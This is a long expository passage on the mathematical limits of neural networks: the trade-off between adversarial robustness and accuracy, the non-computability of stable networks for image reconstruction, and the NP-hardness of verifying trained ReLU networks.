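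Critics of this approach point out that real image classes seem well separated. Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression always lose information, and that human annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. This shows that some labels are uncertain, although annotators also disagree through carelessness. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) uses a weaker requirement, which allows the classifier's answer to change on a small share of the points within the radius. This eases the limit, because the Bayes error still restricts what a classifier can achieve, but only through a much smaller neighbourhood around each input.

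### Networks that are too small for their data

Theorem 2.2 of Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (*European Journal of Applied Mathematics*, November 2025) covers every ReLU network of a fixed architecture, unlike the 2023 theorem. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from the size of the network. Networks that are both robust and accurate exist for the same data, but they have to be larger.

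The data in the proof lie along a line, and the classes alternate. In one version, the first coordinate of the kth point is 1/(k + ½), which gives 0.667, 0.4, 0.286, 0.222 and so on, towards zero. Points with odd k belong to class A and points with even k to class B, and the correct class depends only on the first coordinate. But the second coordinate also reveals the class, because it is zero for class A and a tiny number, say 0.001, for class B. All other coordinates are zero. A network of any size can classify every point correctly by multiplying the second coordinate by 1,000.

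An attacker then sets the second coordinate of the class B points to zero. The right answers stay the same, but all the points now lie on one line. Along a line, each neuron in a single hidden layer switches on or off at most once. A hundred neurons therefore cut the line into at most 101 stretches. On each stretch the output is a straight-line function that can cross the threshold between the classes only once, so the network can change its answer at most 101 times. If the data include the first 1,000 points, classifying them all correctly would take 999 changes, so the network must be wrong on at least 449 points. A network that was right on all the original data is still right on class A, which the attacker hasn't touched. It therefore fails on at least 449 of the 500 class B points after a change of 0.001. The proof works however small the change is, because the second coordinate can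 be as small as one likes.

Further layers multiply the number of stretches. For hidden layers with N₁, N₂, … neurons, the maximum is P = (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…, and the theorem guarantees at least q unstable points, with probability above 1 − p, once the training and validation examples together number at least

C × max(p⁻³, q^(3/2) P^(3/2)).

Here p is the permitted chance of failure. The theorem states only that the constant C exists, but the conditions in the proof make it about 4 million. The table uses p = 0.1 and q = 1 and assumes that nearly all the examples are training data. Its last column gives the radius, measured by the largest change in any coordinate, at which the theorem guarantees that the larger network is robust.

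| Hidden layers | Examples needed, divided by C | Examples needed, with C = 4 million | Guaranteed radius of the larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 neurons | about 1,000 | 4 billion | about 10⁻⁶⁹ |
| Two of 100 neurons | 1.03 million | 4 trillion | about 10⁻⁸¹ |
| Twenty of 999 neurons | 10⁹⁰ | 4 × 10⁹⁶ | about 10⁻⁴¹⁷ |

For small networks, these requirements are far too pessimistic. By a rough count, 100,000 random draws from the distribution in the proof contain well over 1,000 alternations, enough to make a single layer of 100 neurons fail hundreds of times. For deep networks, the problem isn't due to a loose constant, because the theorem has to allow for every setting of the weights, and twenty layers of 999 neurons can in principle produce up to 10⁶⁰ stretches. No dataset will ever contain 10⁹⁰ examples, so the theorem doesn't apply to a network of that shape on any real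 data.

The guarantee also covers a smaller share of the data as the data grow. The guaranteed number of unstable points rises only as the 2/3 power of the number of examples, so eight times as much data guarantees four times as many unstable points, which is half the share. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić write that greater success implies more instabilities, which is true of the guaranteed number but not of the guaranteed share.

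The larger network is stable in a limited sense. It ignores the second coordinate, so it withstands the attack described above at any strength. It is guaranteed to withstand changes in the first coordinate only within a radius of (Cr/p)⁻⁴ for r training examples, which shrinks as the data grow. Much of this shrinkage is unavoidable because the right answers alternate faster and faster near zero. Among 4 trillion examples, the rarest typically lies within 10⁻⁵⁰ of a point where the right answer is different. Ordinary image data can't contain such fine detail. A pixel with 256 brightness levels can produce at most 255 alternations along its own axis, which a single layer of 255 neurons can follow. This construction therefore doesn't apply to such images, though a more intricate one might.

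Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić conclude that standard deep learning, including adversarial training, offers no remedy for the instability in their theorem. They write that if adversarial training makes a network of fixed architecture more stable on these data, it must also reduce the network's performance. They are right for data that meet the theorem's conditions. Their argument relies on counting the stretches that an architecture can produce, so the loss function, the regularisation, and the choice and number of training examples make no difference.

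But the loss of performance can be small. In the same example, 100 hidden neurons are enough to classify the first 100 points by their first coordinate alone. These points make up about 89% of the distribution, and a constant answer is right on about half of the rest. The network is therefore roughly 95% accurate, and no change in the second coordinate affects its output. With 10,000 neurons, the error falls to about 0.5%. The theorem rules out a network of fixed size that is both perfectly accurate and stable, but not one that comes close to both. It also doesn't apply when engineers enlarge the network as their data grow, and Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić say that a change of method might overcome the instability.

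Bubeck and Sellke (2023), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, reached a related conclusion about model size for much more general data. A model needs roughly n parameters to fit n examples, but roughly nd parameters to fit them smoothly, so that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. Here d is the number of input dimensions. If the labels contain noise and a model with P parameters fits them with error below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least √(nd/P), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so nd is about 154 million.

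Their law assumes that the inputs obey an isoperimetric inequality, as points spread evenly over a sphere do. Real photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so the effective d is probably much smaller than 3,072. The law also gives only a lower limit on model size. A large model can fit its data smoothly, but the law doesn't guarantee that it will. A poor Lipschitz constant somewhere in the input space also need not mean a wrong answer near a real image.

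### How far apart are real images?

Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. They found that images of different classes in standard datasets are much farther apart than the usual attack radii. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes is about 0.21 apart in largest-coordinate distance, nearly seven times the usual radius of 8/255.

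If all points of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest possible data point is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. An input that an attacker has moved by less than r is still closer to where it started than to any point of another class. Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off seen in practice to current training methods. In their experiments, some methods failed to make the network smooth near the data, while others made it smooth but generalised poorly. Adding dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) helped.

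The argument requires the separation to hold for every image that could occur, but Yang and colleagues measured it only on the images in the datasets. They acknowledge this, and say that their results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. A sample can be well separated even when no accurate classifier is robust on the distribution, as the example of Tsipras and colleagues shows. Suppose we draw 50,000 inputs from their distribution with 10,000 weak features. Any two inputs with different labels will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, while the attacker can change each feature by only 0.06. These data easily pass the separation test of Yang and colleagues, and the nearest-point classifier labels the whole sample correctly even under attacks many times larger. Yet no classifier with 99% accuracy on the distribution has a robust accuracy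 above 19%.

In many dimensions, therefore, the examples in a dataset are normally far apart even when the classes overlap. The measurements do rule out the explanation that images in the datasets are too close to images of other classes for any classifier to be robust on them. They don't show whether a classifier could be equally robust on new images. The strongest evidence that one could is that people recognise new photographs despite small changes to the pixels.

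### Accuracy under attack

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far larger networks and more data can reduce the trade-off. They trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, the amount of data and the quality of the added computer-generated images. Their best network correctly classified about 94% of unchanged test images, while the best ordinary networks approach 100%. It correctly classified 74% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, at a radius of 8/255.

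These results make Zhang and Sun's calculated limit of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 hard to believe, because it applies to every classifier and is for a radius of 2/255, a quarter as large. An attack can miss weaknesses, so the network's true robust accuracy may be below 74%. But AutoAttack would have to miss a great many for the network to fall below 67.49% at the smaller radius. The discrepancy more likely comes from the estimated distribution.

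Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their results and predicted that robust accuracy would rise slowly with more computation and level off near 90%. This prediction extrapolates from one dataset and one family of training methods, and a better method could change the curve. They also showed people attacked images that their best network had misclassified, and estimated that human accuracy under these attacks is also close to 90%. Some of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels, so a classifier that kept its original answer would have been wrong. Perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is therefore the wrong target. But people could still recognise most of the images that the network misclassified, partly because the attacks targeted the network and not human vision.

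## If a good network exists, can an algorithm compute it?

Human performance suggests that a better classifier than today's is possible, but doesn't show how to compute one. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, but it provides no method for finding those networks. For some problems, mathematicians have proved that no such method exists. Their proofs depend on how an algorithm reads its data.

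### Numbers that are never exact

The proofs use a model of computation with inexact input. An algorithm can access a real number x only through approximations. It can request one with an error of at most 2⁻ᵏ, for any k and as often as it needs, and it must succeed whichever valid approximations it receives.

Bastounis and colleagues chose this model because it resembles ordinary computing. Most software stores numbers in base 2, which can't represent even 1/3 exactly, and rounding during a calculation often has the same effect as a small error in the input.

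Suppose an algorithm has to determine whether x is zero or slightly positive. If x is zero, every approximation it receives may be 0. If it answers "zero" after requesting approximations up to k = 50, it can wrongly give the same answer for x = 2⁻⁵⁰, because it could receive the same approximations. If it keeps requesting approximations and never answers, it fails when x is zero.

Tossing a coin gives the right answer half the time for every x, and no randomised algorithm that always answers can guarantee more. Suppose an algorithm were right at least 60% of the time for every x. When x is zero, it would answer "zero" at least 60% of the time. For some large enough k, it would do so at least 59% of the time without requesting an approximation with error smaller than 2⁻ᵏ. But for x = 2⁻ᵏ it could receive the same approximations, so it would again answer "zero" at least 59% of the time and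 be right at most 41% of the time.

### Where solutions jump

This obstacle does little harm if the solution changes gradually with x. It becomes serious if the solution jumps. In *The Extended Smale's 9th Problem*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) illustrate such a jump with a small linear program, which is a problem of minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The task is to minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to

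x₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ = 1,

where neither x₁ nor x₂ may be negative. If δ is positive, x₂ contributes less to the constraint than x₁ at the same cost, so the best solution is (1, 0). If δ is negative, the best solution is (0, 1/(1 − δ)), which is close to (0, 1) when δ is tiny. If δ is zero, every point on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is equally good.

When δ is zero, an algorithm has to give its output after a finite number of approximations, so it would give the same output for some tiny positive δ and some tiny negative δ. The first coordinate should be 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so the output is wrong by at least 0.5 in at least one of them. The output (0.5, 0.5) is never wrong by more than 0.5 in either coordinate, so an error of 0.5 is trivial to achieve, but no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error. This makes 0.5 the problem's approximation threshold, the error below which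 an easy approximation problem becomes very hard or impossible. If the right-hand side of the constraint were 0.01 instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.005.

The title of the 2021 paper refers to another problem on Smale's list. Smale asked for an algorithm over the real numbers that decides whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution and, if so, finds one, in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić extended the question to inexact inputs and to other optimisation problems. They proved that, for any whole number K above 2, there are classes of inputs for which no algorithm can guarantee K correct digits, meaning an error of at most 10⁻ᴷ. For the same inputs, an algorithm can produce K − 1 digits, but its running time has no upper limit. Producing K − 2 digits takes only polynomial time. The usual measures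 of numerical sensitivity don't reveal this difficulty, because they class these inputs as well-conditioned. Randomised algorithms that always answer can't produce K correct digits with a probability above ½, although algorithms that may run forever can reach ⅔.

Commercial software can also fail near such a jump. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić tested MATLAB, a widely used numerical computing package, on the small linear program with various positive values of δ. At δ = 2⁻²⁴, all three of its methods were accurate to at least seven decimal places. At δ = 2⁻²⁶, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, all three reported success, but two were wrong by 1.4, the distance between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the third was wrong by 0.12.

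This failure was avoidable despite the theorem, because MATLAB can store the numbers in the test exactly, and exact arithmetic would have given (1, 0). The software probably stopped at the wrong solution because its objective value is only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ higher than that of the right one. But if the stored δ were a rounded value, even exact arithmetic could give the wrong solution to the original problem.

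A test of MATLAB's solver for the lasso, a method that looks for solutions with few non-zero entries, shows how running times can grow. With default settings, the error at δ = 2⁻¹⁵ was 1.17. Stricter settings reduced it to 10⁻¹¹, but the calculation took 23 minutes. At δ = 2⁻²⁰, the solver hadn't finished after 12 hours.

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić argue that such failures are not rare. In tests with random inputs, standard solvers often failed to produce two correct digits. Their methods also show that, for one solver and uniformly distributed inputs, the chance of getting any given number of correct digits falls to zero as the number of unknowns grows. But the tests used only one equation for all the unknowns, far less information than a real scanner collects.

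### Training a network to reconstruct images

An MRI scanner often records fewer numbers than the picture has pixels. The measurements are y = Ax + e, where x is the picture, A is a matrix that describes the scanner and e is noise. Many pictures fit the same measurements, so a reconstruction method needs a rule for choosing between them. Basis pursuit picks the x whose entries have the smallest total absolute value, among those for which Ax is within a tolerance of y. This favours pictures with few non-zero entries. Engineers increasingly use neural networks for the same task, and these can produce convincing details that are not in the patient.

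In a March 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Colbrook and colleagues studied networks that solve basis pursuit and two versions of the lasso. They proved that, for any finite collection of measurements, there is a network that gives the right solutions. They then proved that, for any K above 2 and any number L, there is a class of well-conditioned problems on which training algorithms have the limits in the right-hand column. The middle column gives the limits for solving an optimisation problem directly.

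| Correct digits | Solving the problem directly | Training a network to solve it |
|---|---|---|
| K | No algorithm can guarantee a probability above ½ | No training algorithm can guarantee a probability above ½ |
| K − 1 | Possible, with no upper limit on running time | Possible, with no upper limit on the amount of training data |
| K − 2 | Possible in polynomial time | Possible with at most L training samples |

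L can be as low as 1, so there can be a class for which a single training sample is enough for K − 2 digits, no fixed number is enough for K − 1, and no algorithm can reach K digits. The training set here contains approximations of the same samples at every level of precision. An algorithm that needs more data may therefore need more precise copies of samples it already has, and collecting scans from more patients would not necessarily help.

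In an experiment in the 2021 preprint *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, Colbrook and colleagues trained two kinds of network on each of the classes for K = 1, 3 and 6. The errors were about 0.3 and 0.26 for K = 1, 0.003 and 0.0026 for K = 3, and 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for K = 6. Every network was accurate to K − 1 digits but not to K.

The practical importance of the theorem depends on K. If K is 6, the barrier is at an error of about one in a million, which would make no difference to a radiologist. If K is 1, the barrier is at about one in ten, and the resulting picture can be useless. The theorem shows that a class exists for each K, but it doesn't determine the barrier for a particular scanner, which depends on A and on the pictures.

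### Networks that an algorithm can compute

Suppose two pictures are at distance 1 from each other, but their measurements differ by only 0.001. Any method that reconstructs both correctly must change its output by 1 when the measurements change by 0.001, so it is unstable however it was trained. A method can be both accurate and stable only if the matrix A keeps the measurements of different pictures well apart, at least for the kinds of picture that occur in practice.

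Colbrook and colleagues give a sufficient condition of this type. It prevents A from giving nearly the same measurements for two very different pictures when a few non-zero coefficients at each scale of detail can describe each picture. If A meets the condition, an algorithm can compute a stable and accurate network, which they call a FIRENET (fast iterative restarted network). The network's error has three parts: one is proportional to the noise in the measurements, another depends on how far the picture is from having few non-zero coefficients, and the third shrinks exponentially as the number of layers grows. For example, if ten layers divided the third part by 10, sixty layers would divide it by a million.

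For MRI, Colbrook and colleagues prove that A meets the condition with high probability if the scanner takes enough measurements in a suitable random pattern. The algorithm builds the network's layers from the steps of an iterative optimisation method. It needs A and some information about the expected coefficients but no training images, so a FIRENET is closer to a classical solver written as a network than to a network that learns from data.

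Colbrook and colleagues computed worst-case perturbations for a FIRENET and for AUTOMAP, an existing reconstruction network. The perturbations badly degraded AUTOMAP's images, while the FIRENET's remained stable. A FIRENET could also stabilise the output of an unstable network. A third network, trained on images of ellipses, was fairly stable but almost completely erased a detail of a kind missing from its training images. Colbrook and colleagues present FIRENETs as a compromise between stability and accuracy, not as the final answer. The imaging paper *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) treats FIRENETs as evidence that a stable and accurate network is achievable under suitable conditions, but adds that training one is difficult.

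Approximation thresholds do little harm under conditions of this kind. For basis pursuit with a noise tolerance of δ, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić prove that the threshold is at least δ/2 and at most a constant times δ. Computing the solution more accurately than the threshold is intractable, but noise would make the extra digits meaningless. They suggest this explains why such methods work so well in science despite the general impossibility results.

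### Training a classifier to low loss

A radiologist needs one particular picture, but a classifier only has to give the right classes, which many different sets of weights can do. *Computability of Optimizers* (Lee, Boche and Kutyniok, 2023) proves that no algorithm can perfectly minimise the loss for a certain small network. But this result concerns the weights, and networks with very different weights can compute almost the same function.

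Theorem 3.5 of Bastounis and colleagues is stronger because it concerns the network's outputs. It covers ReLU networks of any fixed architecture, with labels 0 and 1. The algorithm only has to compute the outputs, on the training examples, of an approximate minimiser, which is a network whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible. The theorem assumes a loss function for which a loss of at most ε puts every output within a distance d of its label, where d is less than ½. For every randomised algorithm and every probability p below ½, there are training sets on which, with probability greater than p, the algorithm's outputs differ from those of any approximate minimiser by at least 1/4 − 3d/4, which is 0.175 when d = 0.1.

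Theorem 3.5 requires at least 3P training examples, where P is the largest number of straight segments that the architecture can produce along a line. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, P is 101 × 101 = 10,201, so the theorem requires at least 30,603 examples, fewer than CIFAR-10 contains. The theorem about fragile networks of fixed architecture requires far more, but it applies to randomly drawn data, whereas Theorem 3.5 shows only that some bad training sets exist for each algorithm.

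The alternating points used for that theorem also explain the factor of three. This time, the second coordinate is zero for label 0 and t for label 1. If t is positive, a network can reproduce every label exactly from the second coordinate. If t is zero, all the points lie on one line, along which the network's output has at most 10,201 straight stretches. With 30,603 points, some stretch must contain three neighbouring points, whose labels are either 0, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 1. A straight line misses at least one of those three labels by at least ½, so every network of this size does too.

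An algorithm with inexact input can't determine whether t is zero, so it can't determine whether its outputs should be close to the labels or at least ½ away from them at some point. A compromise halfway between the two leaves an error of about ¼, close to the figure in the theorem. Better optimisation can't help, because the difficulty comes from the inexact input rather than from training getting stuck at poor weights.

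In this example, though, nobody would want the network that the algorithm fails to find, because an attacker can defeat it with a change of size t. The larger network, which uses only the first coordinate, is robust, and an algorithm can compute it from approximations because the points are a known distance apart. The example therefore shows that an algorithm may be unable to find a low-loss network of a given size, but not that it would be unable to find a larger, robust one.

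Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) prove in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* that if the labels come from a network of the given architecture, an algorithm can always compute a network that matches them on the training data to within any chosen error. The algorithm tries one network after another until it finds one that fits, and the search must end because a good fit exists. In the example with t, the same search would succeed for every positive t but run forever if t were zero. The result is compatible with Theorem 3.5 because it relies on knowing in advance that a good fit exists.

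Such a search would be far too slow in practice, as Boche, Fojtik and colleagues acknowledge, and it guarantees accuracy only on the training data. If the original network's weights have a known upper limit, the algorithm can also compute how far from the training points the guarantee holds. A fine enough grid of training points would then cover every possible input. But for CIFAR-10 photographs, even a grid with only two values per coordinate would need about 10⁹²⁵ points.

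### Networks that estimate another network's uncertainty

Engineers who can't compute the best network may still want to know how far to trust the one they have. One method trains two additional networks, a lower and an upper one, which together form an interval network. Their outputs always enclose those of the original network, and the gap between them measures uncertainty. In 2026, mathematicians proved that, in general, no algorithm can compute the optimal interval network for reconstruction problems.

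The proof uses two different training pictures whose measurements are either identical or almost identical. Suppose one pixel has the value 0.2 in one picture and 0.6 in the other. If the measurements are identical, the interval at that pixel should cover roughly 0.2 to 0.6, because either picture could have produced them. If the measurements differ at all, the optimal interval has zero width for both pictures, because the network can learn a separate answer for each. An algorithm with inexact input can't determine which case applies.

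The theorem applies to any measurement matrix that loses some information about the picture but not all of it. It gives infinitely many families of training sets for which no algorithm, even a randomised one, can always find an optimal interval network to a certain accuracy. This remains true if the algorithm starts with a perfectly trained original network. The algorithm can be wrong in two ways:

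1. It can report little or no uncertainty when the uncertainty is severe.
2. It can report severe uncertainty when the optimal interval network would report little or none.

In general, the user can't tell which of these errors has occurred. An attacker could also change the intervals substantially with a tiny change to the training data.

The second error is less serious than the first and may even be an improvement. If two very different pictures have measurements that differ by 10⁻¹², any real noise makes them indistinguishable, so a wide interval reflects the uncertainty better than the "optimal" zero. A cautious engineer could therefore widen the interval whenever measurements differ by less than the noise. The result would not be optimal in the theorem's sense, but it would avoid the dangerous error in such cases.

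### Exact real numbers and whole numbers

Letting the computer work with exact real numbers, or restricting the problem to whole numbers, could remove the obstacle.

In *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) consider only inputs that a computer program can calculate to any precision, such as π or √2. Even with these inputs, no algorithm on an ordinary digital computer can always decide whether two numbers are equal. They prove that no digital algorithm can guarantee an error below a certain limit for basis pursuit. They argue that allowing only fractions as inputs doesn't solve the problem, because calculations with fractions can produce numbers such as √2. They also caution that the limit may have nothing to do with the instability of today's networks.

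Boche, Fono and Kutyniok then studied an idealised analogue machine in *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (2022). The Blum–Shub–Smale machine, a mathematical model from 1989, stores any real number exactly and compares two real numbers in a single step, so it can immediately decide whether x is zero. They prove that one program on this machine can solve basis pursuit for every real matrix A of a given size and every y. The program treats the task as minimising a polynomial under polynomial constraints, for which an exact method has long existed. MRI data consist of complex numbers, whose absolute values involve square roots that the machine can't calculate exactly, so for these data they solve a slightly modified problem.

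No such machine exists. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok hope that neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells and can use continuous voltages, may come close to one. But the machine's advantage depends on exact input as well as exact arithmetic. The impossibility theorems of Colbrook and colleagues and of Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić also cover Blum–Shub–Smale machines that read inexact data. Real voltages are noisy, so an analogue chip would have the same difficulty unless its designers found a way around the noise.

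The second change, quantisation, is more realistic. It replaces real numbers with multiples of a fixed unit, such as 0.01 or 1/255, which a computer can treat as whole numbers. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues prove that if the weights and data are whole numbers, and the labels come from a network of the given architecture, an algorithm can compute a network that matches every training label exactly. Any classifier with a limited range of whole-number inputs is also computable, because a program could look up each answer in a table. For CIFAR-10 photographs, that table would have about 10⁷³⁹⁸ entries, so computability in this sense does not imply that a practical algorithm exists.

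Quantising a problem can also change its answers. Suppose the right class changes from A to B at x = 0.33, and a system rounds x to one decimal place. It treats both 0.32 and 0.34 as 0.3 and assigns them to class A, which is wrong for 0.34. To detect every such error, a program would have to decide whether the original x is above or below 0.33, which it can't always do with inexact input. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues prove more generally that if the original problem is not computable, no algorithm can always determine whether the quantised answer is close to the right one.

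### How much does this matter in practice?

One objection to these theorems is that real training data have a fixed number of digits, so a computer can read them completely. This is largely correct for image classification. Each value in a CIFAR-10 photograph is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the number t in the example for Theorem 3.5 would be either zero or at least 1/255, and the algorithm could determine which.

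The theorists have a better reply for image reconstruction, where the stored matrix is a rounded version of one that contains cosines, and the quantities being imaged aren't limited to whole numbers. If the solution jumps between the true matrix and the stored one, a program can solve the stored problem perfectly and still produce the wrong picture. Fixed precision makes this worse in one respect, because the program can't get more digits of the input, as the algorithms in the theorems can.

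Another objection is that nobody needs an optimal network. In the small linear program, MATLAB's wrong solution had almost the same objective value as the right one, and for many purposes it would have been just as good. Most engineers likewise want a low loss and good test results, and don't care which weights produce them. The objection is weaker against Theorem 3.5, which also covers approximate minimisers. But the training sets in the theorem depend on the algorithm, and no evidence shows that ordinary image collections resemble them.

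Computers can reliably solve many cases of some problems that have no general algorithm. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić point to the computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof relies on many linear programs with inexact input, which no algorithm can solve in general. The proof was possible because it needed answers only for particular programs.

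These theorems show that the strongest guarantees require extra conditions, such as the one on A for FIRENETs. None of them shows that an algorithm can't compute a robust classifier for photographs. Even with exact data, computing the best weights can take far too long. Researchers proved decades ago that training certain architectures is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

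## How hard is it to check a network that has already been trained?

A verifier starts with fixed weights, so it avoids the search that makes training hard. For a ReLU network with exact weights, an algorithm can always decide by brute force whether any input in a given set violates a given property. Each neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its value through unchanged. Once we choose which neurons are on, the network is an affine map, and a linear program can look for an input that produces this pattern and violates the property. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a practical verifier has to avoid checking nearly all of them individually.

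### P, NP and co-NP

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems by how fast the necessary computation grows with the size of the problem. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, the question of whether a network gives a different class to some input within 0.1 of a particular photograph is in NP. The proof is a list of the neurons that are on, since a linear program can then quickly find the input. Wurm points out that papers on verification have repeated this argument for a decade, although it is a special case of a theorem Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985.

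Asking whether the network is robust within 0.1 of this photograph is the same question with the answers swapped. The robustness question belongs to co-NP, the class of problems for which every "no" has a short proof that is easy to check.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. If it also belongs to NP, it is NP-complete. Swapping the yes and no answers of an NP-complete problem gives a co-NP-complete problem. Most researchers believe that P does not equal NP, though this is unproven. If they are right, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem.

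### A logical formula inside a network

The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to translate a known NP-complete problem into it. For ReLU networks, a convenient choice is 3-SAT. An example is the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c).

Each bracket is a clause, and the problem is to choose "true" or "false" for every variable so that all the clauses are true. Setting a to true and the other two variables to false works here, because a makes the first clause true and "not b" makes the second true.

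Wurm gives a method for turning any such formula into a network. The network has one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false, although an input can be any real number. It first computes two signals for each variable. For a, they are

A = 2 ReLU(a − ½) − 2 ReLU(a − 1),

A′ = 2 ReLU(½ − a) − 2 ReLU(−a).

Signal A stands for "a is true". It is 0 up to a = ½, rises to 1 at a = 1 and stays there. Signal A′ stands for "a is false". It is 1 up to a = 0, falls to 0 at a = ½ and stays there. The two signals are never both above 0, and both are 0 at a = ½. These signals need four nodes per variable, or 12 in total.

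The next layer adds the three signals in each clause, giving A + B + C for the first clause and A′ + B′ + C for the second. For each sum s, the network computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which equals the smaller of s and 1. This takes two nodes per clause, or four in total. A final node adds the clause values, which makes 17 nodes beyond the inputs. In general, n variables and m clauses need 4n + 2m + 1 nodes.

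At (1, 0, 0), the signals A, B′ and C′ are 1 and the others are 0. Both clause sums are therefore 1, and the output is 2. The table compares this with other inputs.

| Input (a, b, c) | First clause | Second clause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of true clauses. To show that fractional inputs can't give a higher output, we round every input above ½ up to 1 and every other input down to 0. If a clause is false after rounding, all three of its signals were zero before rounding, so it contributed nothing to the output. Every other clause contributes 1 after rounding and contributed at most 1 before. So rounding never lowers the output. For example, (0.8, 0.4, 0.5) rounds to (1, 0, 0), and the output rises from 0.8 to 2. The output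 can therefore reach 2 exactly when the formula has a solution.

This becomes a question about robustness if we add a second score that is always 1.5. The network answers "solved" if its original output is at least 1.5 and "unsolved" otherwise. At (½, ½, ½) the answer is "unsolved". The inputs within largest-coordinate distance ½ of this point include every combination of zeros and ones. If the formula has a solution, the original output reaches 2 at one of these inputs and the answer changes. If it has none, the original output never exceeds 1 and the answer stays the same. The network is therefore robust at radius ½ around this point exactly when the formula has no solution.

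For larger formulas, we replace 1.5 with m − ½. A formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses becomes a network with 12,001 nodes. That is small by current standards, but there are about 10³⁰¹ ways to assign the variables. A sound and complete verifier that ran in polynomial time on every ReLU network would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved the original theorem in 2017, and Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later showed that it holds even for very simple networks. Because checking robustness is co-NP-complete, if every robust network had a short certificate, NP would equal co-NP, which most researchers consider unlikely. If they are right, some robust networks have no short certificate, so a faster search couldn't find one.

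Other safety properties are just as hard to check. Regulators require some credit-scoring and insurance models to produce a score that never falls when a particular input rises. Wurm proves that deciding whether a network has this property is co-NP-complete. The same is true of deciding whether the output is completely independent of secret inputs. Existing verifiers can check both properties once someone has translated them into a suitable form. Engineers can avoid checking the first property by choosing an architecture that guarantees it whatever the weights.

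### Approximate answers

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a network's maximum output within any factor is NP-hard, including for networks with only one hidden layer.

Suppose we add a layer to the 17-node network that subtracts 1 from its output and applies another ReLU. The new maximum is 1 if the formula has a solution and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1,000 of this maximum would return at least 0.001 in the first case and 0 in the second, so even such a poor approximation would solve 3-SAT.

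Another possible shortcut is to divide the margin at an input by an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which gives a radius within which the network is robust. But Froese and colleagues show that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and that approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard with two. A verifier can still use an easily computed upper bound, but no fast method can guarantee that the bound is close to the true value for every network. The problem is easier for some restricted architectures. For example, if the architecture makes the output a convex function of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute one version of the constant.

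### Few inputs or few layers

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is affine on each one. A verifier can check these regions one at a time. A single hidden layer of 100 neurons creates at most about 167,000 regions with three inputs, but about 19 trillion with ten. For h hidden layers of n neurons and d inputs, the upper bound grows roughly as n^(hd), which is about 10⁵¹ for five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons.

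This method takes polynomial time if the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed. With two inputs and two hidden layers, for example, the work grows roughly as n⁴. Each additional input or layer raises the exponent, so the work grows faster with n.

An algorithm would be much better if d affected only a separate multiplier in its running time. Such an algorithm exists for the related question of whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two different inputs the same output. Its running time is (d + 1)^d times a fixed power of the number of neurons. When d is 10, the multiplier is about 26 billion, but it doesn't grow with the number of neurons. Theorists call a problem with this type of algorithm fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT.

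Froese and colleagues give strong evidence that verification is not FPT. They start from a version of the clique problem, which asks whether a group of n people contains k people who all know each other. Trying every possible group of k takes time that grows roughly as nᵏ. The standard conjecture, written FPT ≠ W[1], is that no algorithm can solve the problem in time equal to a fixed power of n multiplied by a factor that depends only on k. Froese and colleagues turn the problem into a network with one hidden layer and a number of inputs proportional to k. An FPT algorithm for checking whether such a network's output can be positive would therefore refute the conjecture.

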